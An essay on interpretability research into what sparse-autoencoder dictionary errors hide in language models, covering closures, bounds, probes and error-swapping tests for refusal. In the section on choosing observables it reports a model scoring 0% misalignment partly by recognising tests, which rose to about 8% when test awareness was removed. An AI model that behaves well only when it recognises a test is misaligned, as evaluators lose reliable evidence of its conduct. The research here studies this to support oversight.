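Ameisen and colleagues measured the consequences by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects at later layers. They changed earlier features, added random directions, or added the directions to which particular features respond. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. This is the error we would expect if the effects had equal length, since a cosine of 0.8 would then give a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the squared length. So after one layer the local model's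 response is roughly the right size but points about 37° away from the true response.

The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and were worse in the size of the response than in its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly the cause. In the real network, normalisation limits how far a change can grow.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors, but their responses were no more faithful and showed signs of being slightly less faithful. This is the clearest sign so far that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results for dictionaries, as they do for fluids.

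Other checks were more favourable. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the change in later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. However, they point out that with frozen attention, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match, because it follows from fixed weights. The real test of the graph is therefore the indirect effects, where the second feature goes on to change a third.

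These experiments provide a baseline for testing closures. A local replacement model is a closure that predicts the same error however the features change. A closure that lets the error change with the features should reproduce the effects of a change more accurately over several layers. If it doesn't, the error's response probably depends on information that the features lack.

### Training a dictionary through the network

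End-to-end dictionaries are the closest counterpart of training through the solver. The experimenter replaces an activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and trains the dictionary to preserve the network's output:

loss = KL(original output, output from c) + λ‖z‖₁

This KL divergence compares only the outputs, so it can stay low despite a large dictionary error if that error has little effect on later layers. This fits Lee and Heimersheim's measurements.

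The toy network shows how the choice of loss can change what a dictionary learns. Suppose the dictionary can keep only one of the two numbers, a or r, but can add a constant to make up for the other's average effect. Ordinary training keeps a, because dropping r adds only 0.094 to the squared error, compared with 1 for dropping a.

Now train on the value of a after L more layers, which is a + L·r². Dropping a still costs 1. Dropping r costs L² times the variance of r²:

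| Layers after the dictionary | Cost of dropping a | Cost of dropping r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.24 |

From nine layers on, end-to-end training would keep r, the number that ordinary training discards. More than half of the loss from discarding r comes from the rare inputs, so this result depends on the training data including them. Without them, r² would always be 0.09, so a constant could replace it exactly and keeping r would bring no benefit.

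This kind of training is in some ways easier for networks than for fluids, because language models are already built to be differentiated and a forward pass through Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, fewer than the 50 steps that Agdestein used. But a dictionary trained end-to-end at a single layer still receives only true activations. Full training through the solver would mean training the dictionaries at all layers together, each on the outputs of the ones before it.

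However, a dictionary that only has to preserve the network's output may do so in a way the network does not. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders to match the MLP outputs at every layer partly for this reason, although they say this does not guarantee that the transcoders work the way the network does. One compromise is to add the errors at later layers to the end-to-end loss, which rewards the dictionary for preserving the network's later intermediate states as well as its output.

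### When the features themselves are wrong

A closure can pass both tests even if the features mean nothing. In an extreme case, a dictionary could copy each activation perfectly but give its features meaningless labels. m would be zero and every run would be exact, but we would learn nothing about the network.

Real dictionaries may have a milder version of this problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries on artificial activations with known directions. The dictionaries found only 7 to 9% of those directions, even though they explained about 71% of the variance and had the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once, 20.

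Another kind of dictionary, which keeps exactly k features on every input, recovered 43% of the directions, or 99.9% when all directions were equally common. So the failure depends on both the training method and the data. The artificial activations also had only 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical cosine is about 0.02, which might make the true directions easier to separate.

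Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal dictionaries. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through the dictionary's features, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal dictionaries.

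In one version, the "random" directions were partly trained. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. That is a lot in a space where unrelated directions have cosines near 0.02. The comparison still shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

The random seed used in training can also matter. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied a model that estimates galaxy properties from images and from masks that mark detected objects. Moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the estimated brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries on the model's activations, used their features to steer the model back toward its original estimate, and measured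 how much of the lost brightness was recovered.

Recovery ranged from 26% to 75%. Three dictionaries that differed only in their random seed recovered 63%, 64% and 46%. The dictionary with the lowest FVU, 0.023, recovered 54%, while the best one for steering had an FVU of 0.067. Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than adding the average difference between activations with correct and displaced masks.

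This result comes from one task in one astronomy model, and language models may behave differently. But a closure depends on the particular features its dictionary learned. If a closure works for one dictionary, a researcher should repeat the test with dictionaries trained from several seeds before concluding anything about the network.

Cross-layer transcoders raise a further problem, because they can produce the right output by the wrong route. Consider a small network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer outputs 1 if both are true:

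first layer: ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer: ReLU(sum of the four − 1)

A cross-layer transcoder can skip the second step. Only four input combinations give the answer 1, so four features in the first layer can each activate on one of them and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on all other valid inputs. The transcoder is then correct on all 16 inputs, but its graph shows one step instead of the network's two.

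The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes to all later layers. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two features that write one such vector each have a total of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature also writes what a later feature would have written.

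Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder compressed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the original model does rely on that reinforcement, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

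Changing an intermediate step would reveal the shortcut in the small network. If we delete the first layer's results before they reach the second layer, the network's answer always becomes 0, while the transcoder's answer stays the same. Running the replacement model on ordinary inputs would not reveal the shortcut, because every output is correct.

An unusual input can also reveal it. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the first layer's results add up to 2 and the network outputs 1. But the four shortcut features all stay at 0, so the transcoder outputs 0.

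## Separation of scales and bounds on what the error can do

However many prompts a researcher tests, the dictionary error could still do something dangerous on the next one. Only a bound can rule that out. Let X be a safety observable, such as a refusal score, and let X(x) be its value when the later layers run on the activation x. A useful bound would be a small number ε such that

|X(c + e) − X(c)| ≤ ε

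for every dictionary error e that can occur. A researcher could then leave e unexplained and still rely on what the readable features imply about X.

### When fine detail averages out

Physicists use a family of methods called renormalisation to work out which fine details of a system affect its large-scale behaviour. Each step starts with coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a coarser one, for example by treating a block of neighbouring atoms as one unit. Rescaling then adjusts the units so that we can compare the new description with the old one.

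A simple case needs only random numbers. Take many independent draws from one distribution, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2. We can follow the distribution through its cumulants, a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, and for a Gaussian all the others are zero. Each step multiplies the k-th cumulant by 2^(1 − k/2):

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
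| --- | --- | --- |
| First (mean) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Physicists call a property relevant if it grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same. Here the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal and everything else is irrelevant. Very different starting distributions therefore end up close to a Gaussian.

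The details disappear because each sum combines many independent draws. If each layer of the toy network averaged many independent copies of the hidden number r, the rare large values of r would hardly matter. But the network carries a single r forward, so those values don't average out.

### A research agenda for bounds

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building interpretability tools on renormalisation. The main property it aims for is separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. This is close to informational closure, but adds a numerical limit on how much the details can affect that behaviour. Which details are relevant depends on the observable, so a direction that hardly affects next-token prediction may still matter for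 refusal.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff. Training sets an implicit cutoff, because a finite network learns structure only down to some level of detail. The researcher's tool sets an explicit one, for example through the number of features in a dictionary. They recommend choosing the explicit cutoff to respect the implicit one. Current dictionaries probably stop well short of the implicit cutoff, since Claude had learned about individual coffee shops that had no features in a dictionary of 13 million. The dictionaries' error therefore contains structure that the network has learned, and researchers can't dismiss it as noise below the network's resolution.

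The paper sets out a research agenda and proves no bound for any network. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales in toy models first, and warn that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings. Howard and colleagues' work on Gaussian processes, which describe some very wide networks, is the closest to a closure among the results they review. Howard and colleagues removed the patterns too weak to learn from the available data and compensated by adjusting one number, the assumed noise level. On many real datasets, the method can predict how prediction error falls with more data. This is a successful closure of the friction type, but it concerns average error in a model much simpler than a transformer.

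Greenspan and colleagues would prefer a strict limit on the influence of every neglected component, but the guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic: given the coarse description, the neglected components usually have little influence. The difference matters for rare inputs. Over one layer, the toy network satisfies the probabilistic version with ε = 0.09 on 99.9% of inputs, but the true effect on the remaining 0.1% is 4.

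They also note that a scheme could fail by using the wrong scale, putting the cutoff in the wrong place, or discarding a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes large-scale behaviour. To check for such failures, they suggest disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring the observable. This test could refute a claimed bound but not establish one, because an untried disturbance might have a larger effect.

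### Objections and replies

Physicists can usually order the parts of a system by distance or energy, but a network has no agreed equivalent. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier essay on the same programme, names at least three candidates: the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data. A physicist commented that the essay had not named a regulator, the rule that decides which contributions a calculation leaves out, and asked what would justify one for a network. The reply to this comment offered the ratio of depth to width as one cutoff and a property of the data as another, but said more work was needed to relate the two.

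Greenspan and colleagues answer that the choice of scale matters little in physics, where many choices lead to the same large-scale theory. Nobody has shown that the same is true of networks.

Attention raises a second difficulty, because one attention layer can combine information from neighbouring and distant tokens. Critics suspect that this mixes the scales too thoroughly for renormalisation to separate them. Supporters reply that long-range links only require a different kind of renormalisation, and that "near" could be defined by something other than position in the text. The objection is still serious for bounds, because in physics, limits on what small scales can do often come from locality, the rule that parts interact mainly with their neighbours.

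Critics also point out that many small-scale laws produce the same large-scale law, so nobody can work backwards from the coarse description to the fine one. Supporters say they aren't trying to. A closure doesn't require it either, because it only has to supply the error's effect, not its contents. But if a bound on X failed, the coarse description would be little help in finding out why.

One reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked what the method could reveal about a tiger, given chemical measurements from every point in its body. Renormalisation works best on systems with many similar parts, but a tiger has specialised organs, and a trained network may also have specialised parts. One author replied with the example of impurities in a crystal. Physicists model the regular crystal statistically, treat the nearest few impurities individually, and count the distant ones as noise. The equivalent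 for a network would be to trace a few circuits in detail and model the rest statistically.

The same reply suggests researchers should at least model the difference between a network and its interpretation as approximately Gaussian, instead of only measuring its size. This random-draw closure would be easy to test, but a Gaussian describes only averages and correlations, so it would leave out a rare feature the dictionary never learned.

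### Multiplying the gains of the layers

A bound does not require a theory of scales. Define a layer's gain as the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two activations. Suppose that the error is 20% as long as the activation, that 20 layers remain, and that each has a gain of 1.2. The final activation can then change by at most

0.2 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 7.7

times the original activation's length. A change that large could replace the activation with a completely different one, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

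The assumed error, 20% of the activation's length, is also optimistic. If we ignore the average activation, it corresponds to an FVU of 4%, but the fitted curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B gives an FVU of 22% for a dictionary of a million features. Limiting the final change to a tenth of the activation's length would require an FVU of about 7 in a million. In a replacement model, with a new error of 0.2 at each of 20 layers, the bound on the final change rises from 7.7 to about 37.

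The calculation is so loose because it assumes that every layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a gain of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. For 20 of these alternating layers, the bound is about a million, while the true gain is still 1.

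If the next dictionary uses thresholds, the missing term m has no finite gain, because feature strengths jump at the threshold. A smooth observable is therefore easier to bound than the feature strengths.

A bound of this kind holds on rare inputs only if the assumed limit on the error's length also holds on them. The FVU is an average, so it doesn't provide such a limit. In the toy network, the root-mean-square error is 0.31, but the error on rare inputs is 2. A monitor could instead measure the error's length on each new prompt, which takes only one pass through the dictionary.

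### Bounds around a single input

A tighter method uses the derivative of all the later layers together at one activation. In the two-layer example, this gives the true gain of 1, because the stretching cancels when the two layers' matrices are multiplied. For a single observable X, one backward pass computes the gradient, and a small error e can change X by at most about the length of the gradient times the length of e.

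This holds only while the gradient stays nearly constant. In the toy network, the gradient at the resolved state is zero, so the linearised limit misses the effect of 4 on rare inputs. A limit M on the second derivative between c and x would repair it:

|X(c + e) − X(c)| ≤ ‖gradient at c‖ · ‖e‖ + ½ M ‖e‖²

For r², M is 2 and the right side equals r², so the bound is exact. In a transformer, finding M means bounding the network's behaviour over the whole region between c and x, which is again a worst-case problem. If a ReLU unit switches on or off within that region, there is no finite M, because the network's slope changes abruptly there.

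A linearised limit computed on one prompt therefore gives no information about a rare prompt far from it. Recomputing the limit for each prompt helps only if the error is small enough for the gradient to approximate its effect well.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most work on formally verifying networks has also been local, proving that an output is stable near a particular input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved bounds on accuracy over all inputs, using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies the numbers it attends to.

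This explanation leaves out small parts of the model. In experiments, researchers usually replace such parts with zeros or averages, but a proof has to hold whatever those parts do. Gross and colleagues therefore gave them the values that would harm performance most, a method they call pessimal ablation. For a dictionary, the corresponding step would be to replace e with the worst possible error of the same length.

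The cheaper proofs guaranteed much less, even though the models' true accuracy was 99.9% on average:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking those one by one | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path to the output more cheaply | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

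Some of this loss comes from treating related quantities as if they were independent. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to the 70.2% in the table by keeping track of a shared quantity in sums like this.

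Small errors with no known structure were harder to handle. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, determines nearly all of the attention scores. The table of scores is the product of four matrices, and keeping only the main pattern of that product leaves a small error. To save computation, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately. Those errors were small too, but in the worst case they combined into an error orders of magnitude larger than the true one, so the resulting proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

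This happened inside one attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound in practice. The same could easily be true of dictionary errors, because they are what remains after training has extracted the structure it could find, and a language model has dozens of layers.

The proofs weight rare inputs only by how often they occur. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs uncovered, and an attacker could choose any of them. To protect against this, a proof would have to cover every input in some dangerous class.

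*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter limit from a shorter proof. The grading is useful even when the limit is too weak for safety. A dictionary could be graded this way by how much an explanation based on its features improves on one that treats the whole layer as unknown. For guarantees, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic ones about how errors typically combine.

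### Truncating the statistics

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs project, has developed a heuristic method of this kind called cumulant propagation. It describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants and calculates how the next layer changes them, without running the network on any input. When a layer is nonlinear, its output cumulants depend on higher-order cumulants of its input, just as the equation for ⟨u²⟩ contains ⟨u³⟩. The method therefore tracks cumulants up to some order K and neglects most of the rest. Fluid dynamicists would call this a moment closure.

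Suppose a number starts as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each layer squares it. With K = 2, we keep only the mean and variance, and treat the number as Gaussian again after each layer:

| Layers | True mean | Estimated mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 105 | 25 |

The squared numbers are far from Gaussian, and by the third layer the neglected cumulants affect the mean. A wide network with random weights is easier because each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions, which makes it nearly Gaussian, like the repeated sums of random numbers.

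*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved that this works for random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. The mean squared error of the estimated average output falls as 1/n^K, where n is the width. For small enough errors, the best version of the method needs n times less computation than random sampling.

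In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so deeper networks would need to be wider. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

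The results for rare events are the most interesting for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the error was under 30% of the true value. Random sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero. It usually misses the event and returns zero, but about one run in a hundred produces the event and gives an estimate about 100 times too high.

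But this is an estimate, not a bound. The theorem limits only the average error over randomly drawn weights, so the error for one particular network could be much larger. The method also assumes that low-order cumulants determine how often rare events occur. This is reasonable when an output is extreme because many ordinary contributions add up, but less so when a specific trigger causes it.

### Rare inputs in trained networks

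The toy network has such a trigger. If we divide each cumulant of r by the matching power of r's standard deviation to make them comparable, the fourth is −0.27 and the sixth is 67. Both are zero for a Gaussian. Anyone who stopped at the fourth would take r to be nearly Gaussian. But a Gaussian with the same variance would reach 2 or −2 about 7 times in 100 billion inputs, while r does so once in a thousand. The Gaussian would still give exactly the right average for the missing term, because the average of r² is just the variance.

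ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives this as the reason not to expect cumulant propagation to work on networks with trained or arbitrary weights, where the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC hopes to handle trained networks by giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order terms to track and updating that advice at each training step. In the toy network, the advice would be to track the sixth cumulant of r, or to record that r has two rare values.

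This work rests on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, no longer than its parameters, that would let an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC expects such an estimator to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. But the accuracy of an estimate for rare inputs depends on which conditions it assumes are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, multiplying gives 10⁻¹⁸, which no feasible number of samples could measure. If they share a hidden cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

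By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. Wu and colleagues still list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is reliable only for random weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, meant as hard test cases for complete understanding. Gemma 2 2B has over a million times as many parameters as the largest of these.

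ARC intends these explanations to be read by an algorithm, not by people, and the algorithm would return an estimate. The explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. For a dictionary, this suggests that people could read the resolved state while an algorithm estimates how often the error could change X by more than ε.

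## Telling whether the error carries safety-relevant computation

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound on what the dictionary error does in a language model, but researchers can still test whether it matters for safety. The proposed procedure is to choose a safety observable, probe for it, swap errors between inputs, fit a closure, and repeat the tests on unusual inputs. Researchers have tried parts of this, mostly for other purposes, but nobody appears to have run the whole procedure.

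### Choosing what to measure

Refusal is a convenient observable because researchers can often tie it to one direction in the activations. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses this direction in Gemma 2 2B as the quantity to explain. The paper can then investigate how the model produces this direction, which is easier than investigating how it comes to refuse.

However, a single refusal score may be too coarse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions related to refusal. Strengthening any of them makes the model refuse more often, but they differ in whether it refuses by, for example, citing a policy, asking for missing context or softly deflecting the request. A dictionary error could therefore change the kind of refusal without changing the refusal score.

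A score can also measure the wrong thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. If a researcher had used the original test score as the observable, swapping errors might not have changed it, simply because the model behaved well whenever it recognised the test.

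### Probing for harmful intent

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful request", from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The proposal is to train one probe on the full activation x, one on the reconstruction c and one on the error e.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the first two on Gemma 2 9B. They labeled each prompt by whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text that tries to get around a model's safeguards). They also added harmless transformations, which are prompts that contain harmful text but ask for something harmless, such as a count of its words. They ran a harder test on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless transformations that were not in the training data.

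They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the harder test. Probes on the reconstruction scored lower by these amounts:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
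| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original dictionary, the loss is about 27 times as large on the harder test as on new prompts of the same kind. On the harder test, the reconstruction probe puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the full-activation probe. Someone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the error held almost nothing relevant to harmful intent.

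Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the dictionary discards relevant information. That is plausible, but c could still contain the information in a form that the probe did not learn from the training prompts. A researcher could check by training a new probe on half of the harder prompts and testing it on the other half. If the new probe did as well on c as on x, the problem would be with the old probe rather than the dictionary.

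A probe on e can succeed even when the error holds no information that c lacks. If a dictionary merely shrinks every activation, for example, a probe on e does exactly as well as one on c. The better test is whether a probe on both c and e beats one on c alone.

There is a quick calculation to do first. If w is the list of weights in the probe on x, its score splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·c + w·e

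On text like the dictionary's training data, c and e are nearly uncorrelated, so the variances add up too. The share of the score's variance that comes from the error is then:

variance of w·e / variance of w·x

This is the FVU for a single direction. A dictionary with an overall FVU of 0.2 could have a value of 0.02 or 0.9 in the direction that matters for refusal. A high value indicates where to look for lost information, but it doesn't prove that the information is lost, since a probe trained on c might find it in another direction.

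A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, in the DeepMind test, prompts with successful jailbreaks still counted as harmful, and the probe on x classified nearly all prompts correctly. So on many prompts where the model complied, its activations presumably contained the information that the request was harmful.

Probes can also succeed for irrelevant reasons. In an early version of the test, all the questions were in the harmless set, because the harmful prompts were all instructions. Smith and colleagues noticed this when a feature for question marks separated the two sets well, and they corrected the formatting before training the final probes. A probe on the error has no readable features that could reveal such a mistake, so it needs to be tested on prompts from several unrelated sources.

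### When a few features are not enough

Many studies train probes on a handful of dictionary features instead of the whole reconstruction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did so for 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To imitate a practitioner choosing among methods, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They did this once with five ordinary kinds of probe and once with dictionary probes added.

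With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or giving up to half of the examples random labels. The dictionary probes still did not improve average performance. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as sentences in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

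This is limited evidence about the dictionary error because the probes used at most 128 features, so they could fail even if the full reconstruction contained everything they needed. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered prompts by 0.024, so part of the problem on this task was an irrelevant feature rather than the dictionary error.

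The DeepMind results are consistent with this. A single feature was a poor probe for harmful intent, and a probe using about 20 features could fit the training prompts but did worse on the harder test than a probe using the full activation. Probes on a few features therefore measure something different from probes on the whole reconstruction, and only comparing the whole reconstruction with the full activation isolates what the dictionary leaves out.

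Smith and colleagues cite a study of biology-related misuse in which dictionary features had a slight advantage over ordinary probes, because taking each feature's highest value over the whole prompt picked up information spread across many tokens. They also cite work by Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour, in which ordinary linear probes did better.

### Equal errors can lose different information

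Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with equal variance. The first indicates whether a request is harmful, and the second indicates its language. One dictionary keeps only the first number and another keeps only the second. Both have an FVU of 50% and one active feature, but a probe can detect harm only from the first dictionary's reconstruction.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version of this and shows that training can exploit it. The paper adds a term to the usual loss that penalises a dictionary when linear probes fitted to c make different predictions from probes fitted to x. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the disagreement between the two sets of probes by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, without increasing reconstruction error. About two-thirds of randomly chosen prediction targets clearly benefited, but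 9 to 10% clearly got worse.

He also inserted the reconstructions into the network without retraining its later layers. On ordinary text, the new dictionaries changed the output slightly less than the usual ones did. But on prompts where GPT-2 has to choose the correct one of two names, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. A newly fitted probe can adapt to a distorted activation but the network's later layers can't, so better probe results do not guarantee that the network can use the same information.

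In an artificial dataset, Deshpande instead specified which family of targets training should protect. Disagreement on new targets from that family fell by 25%, again with no increase in reconstruction error. This suggests that a developer could train a dictionary to preserve chosen safety observables. However, nobody has shown that this works for refusal in a language model, and it would protect only the observables the developer thought to include.

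### Swapping errors between inputs

To find out whether the network uses the error, the experimenter has to change it. If a harmful request has activation c₁ + e₁ and a harmless one has activation c₂ + e₂, the experimenter can keep c₁, replace e₁ with e₂, run the remaining layers and measure the observable. The AI Safety Camp team used swaps like this for verb agreement, and the same method should work for refusal.

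The two requests should be as similar as possible. A harmful request and a harmless instruction to count the words in that request, like those in the DeepMind test, share most of their text but differ in what the user wants. The experimenter can make the swap at the token that ends the user's turn, where probes for harmful intent work nearly as well as probes that search the whole prompt. Swapping there avoids matching up two prompts of different lengths, but it misses errors that act through earlier tokens.

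It is worth measuring all four combinations. Suppose the observable is the log-odds of refusing, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Error from the harmful request | Error from the harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features from the harmful request | 4 | 1 |
| Features from the harmless request | −3 | −4 |

With the harmful request's features, swapping the error reduces the probability of refusal from 98% to 73%. With the harmless request's features, the same swap reduces it from 5% to 2%. These are drops of 3 and 1 in log-odds, so the error matters more when the features indicate harm. Testing only with the harmless request's features would have made the error look unimportant.

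A drop from 4 to 1 is not enough on its own, because almost any large disturbance might make a model less likely to refuse. The swap adds the vector e₂ − e₁ to the activation, so this difference is what the controls should match:

- Add the difference between the errors of two unrelated harmless prompts, rescaled to the length of e₂ − e₁. This matches the size of the change and the kinds of direction in which real errors vary.
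- Replace e₁ with the error from a different harmful request. If refusal falls just as much, the cause is probably the mismatch between features and error, not information about harm.
- Subtract e₂ − e₁ instead of adding it. A specific signal should then push the refusal score the other way, at least for small changes, whereas general damage may lower it in both directions.

The experimenter should also run the dictionary on c₁ + e₂. If features that were off in c₁ turn on, part of the effect comes from readable features rather than the error.

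If the swap has a clear effect and the controls don't, something in the error can change refusal in this setting. The result would not identify what that something is, or show that it is a computation rather than a copy of information the features also carry. A swap with no effect is harder to interpret, because both errors may contribute equally to the score or later layers may compensate for the change. Replacing the error with its average, and measuring the next resolved state as well as the final score, would make either possibility easier to detect.

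### Finding the inputs on which a closure fails

A swap tests one pair of prompts, while a closure can cover many. For a safety observable X, the quantity to predict is the total effect of the error at one layer:

Δ = X(x) − X(c)

The researcher measures Δ on a large set of prompts, fits a rule that predicts it from c, and tests the rule on new prompts. A second rule of the same kind gets the full activation x as its input. Comparing the two helps to separate missing information from a bad rule:

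| Rule given c | Rule given x | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | The features largely determine the error's effect |
| Fails | Works | The error contains something that the features lack |
| Fails | Fails | The rule is too simple or has too few examples |

The individual failures matter more than the average score, because the dangerous cases may be as rare as the toy network's one input in a thousand. A researcher who tests 100,000 prompts should read the hundred with the largest gaps between the true and predicted Δ. If most of them are jailbreaks or requests in one language, the researcher can run further swaps on prompts of that kind.

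Dictionaries may be useful for this search despite their poor record as detectors. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern concepts the researcher chose in advance, such as "mentions a basketball player". Dictionaries have done better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. One study used them to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it. Researchers could use the same method to look for properties of a prompt that predict when a closure fails.

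A dictionary cannot identify a concept it never learned. Because the aim is to describe the prompts, the search could instead use a dictionary for a different model, as Smith and colleagues suggest for finding faults in datasets. That dictionary may still have the same gaps if its training text was similar.

If the closure works on every group of prompts tested, the error's effect on X can be predicted from the readable features on those prompts. A researcher could then include that effect in an explanation without knowing what the error contains. The tests don't establish this for other observables or for prompts unlike the ones tested.

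### Inputs unlike the dictionary's training text

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, compared two dictionaries for the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on general web text and the other on real conversations with chatbots. They tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from a few features of each dictionary.

The web-text dictionary's most relevant feature was too general, and using it to change the model's behaviour worked less well than using the refusal direction itself. The chat dictionary gave a much sparser, more accurate and more readable reconstruction of that direction. Both dictionaries described the same network, so whether refusal ended up in the features or in the error depended on the text used to train the dictionary.

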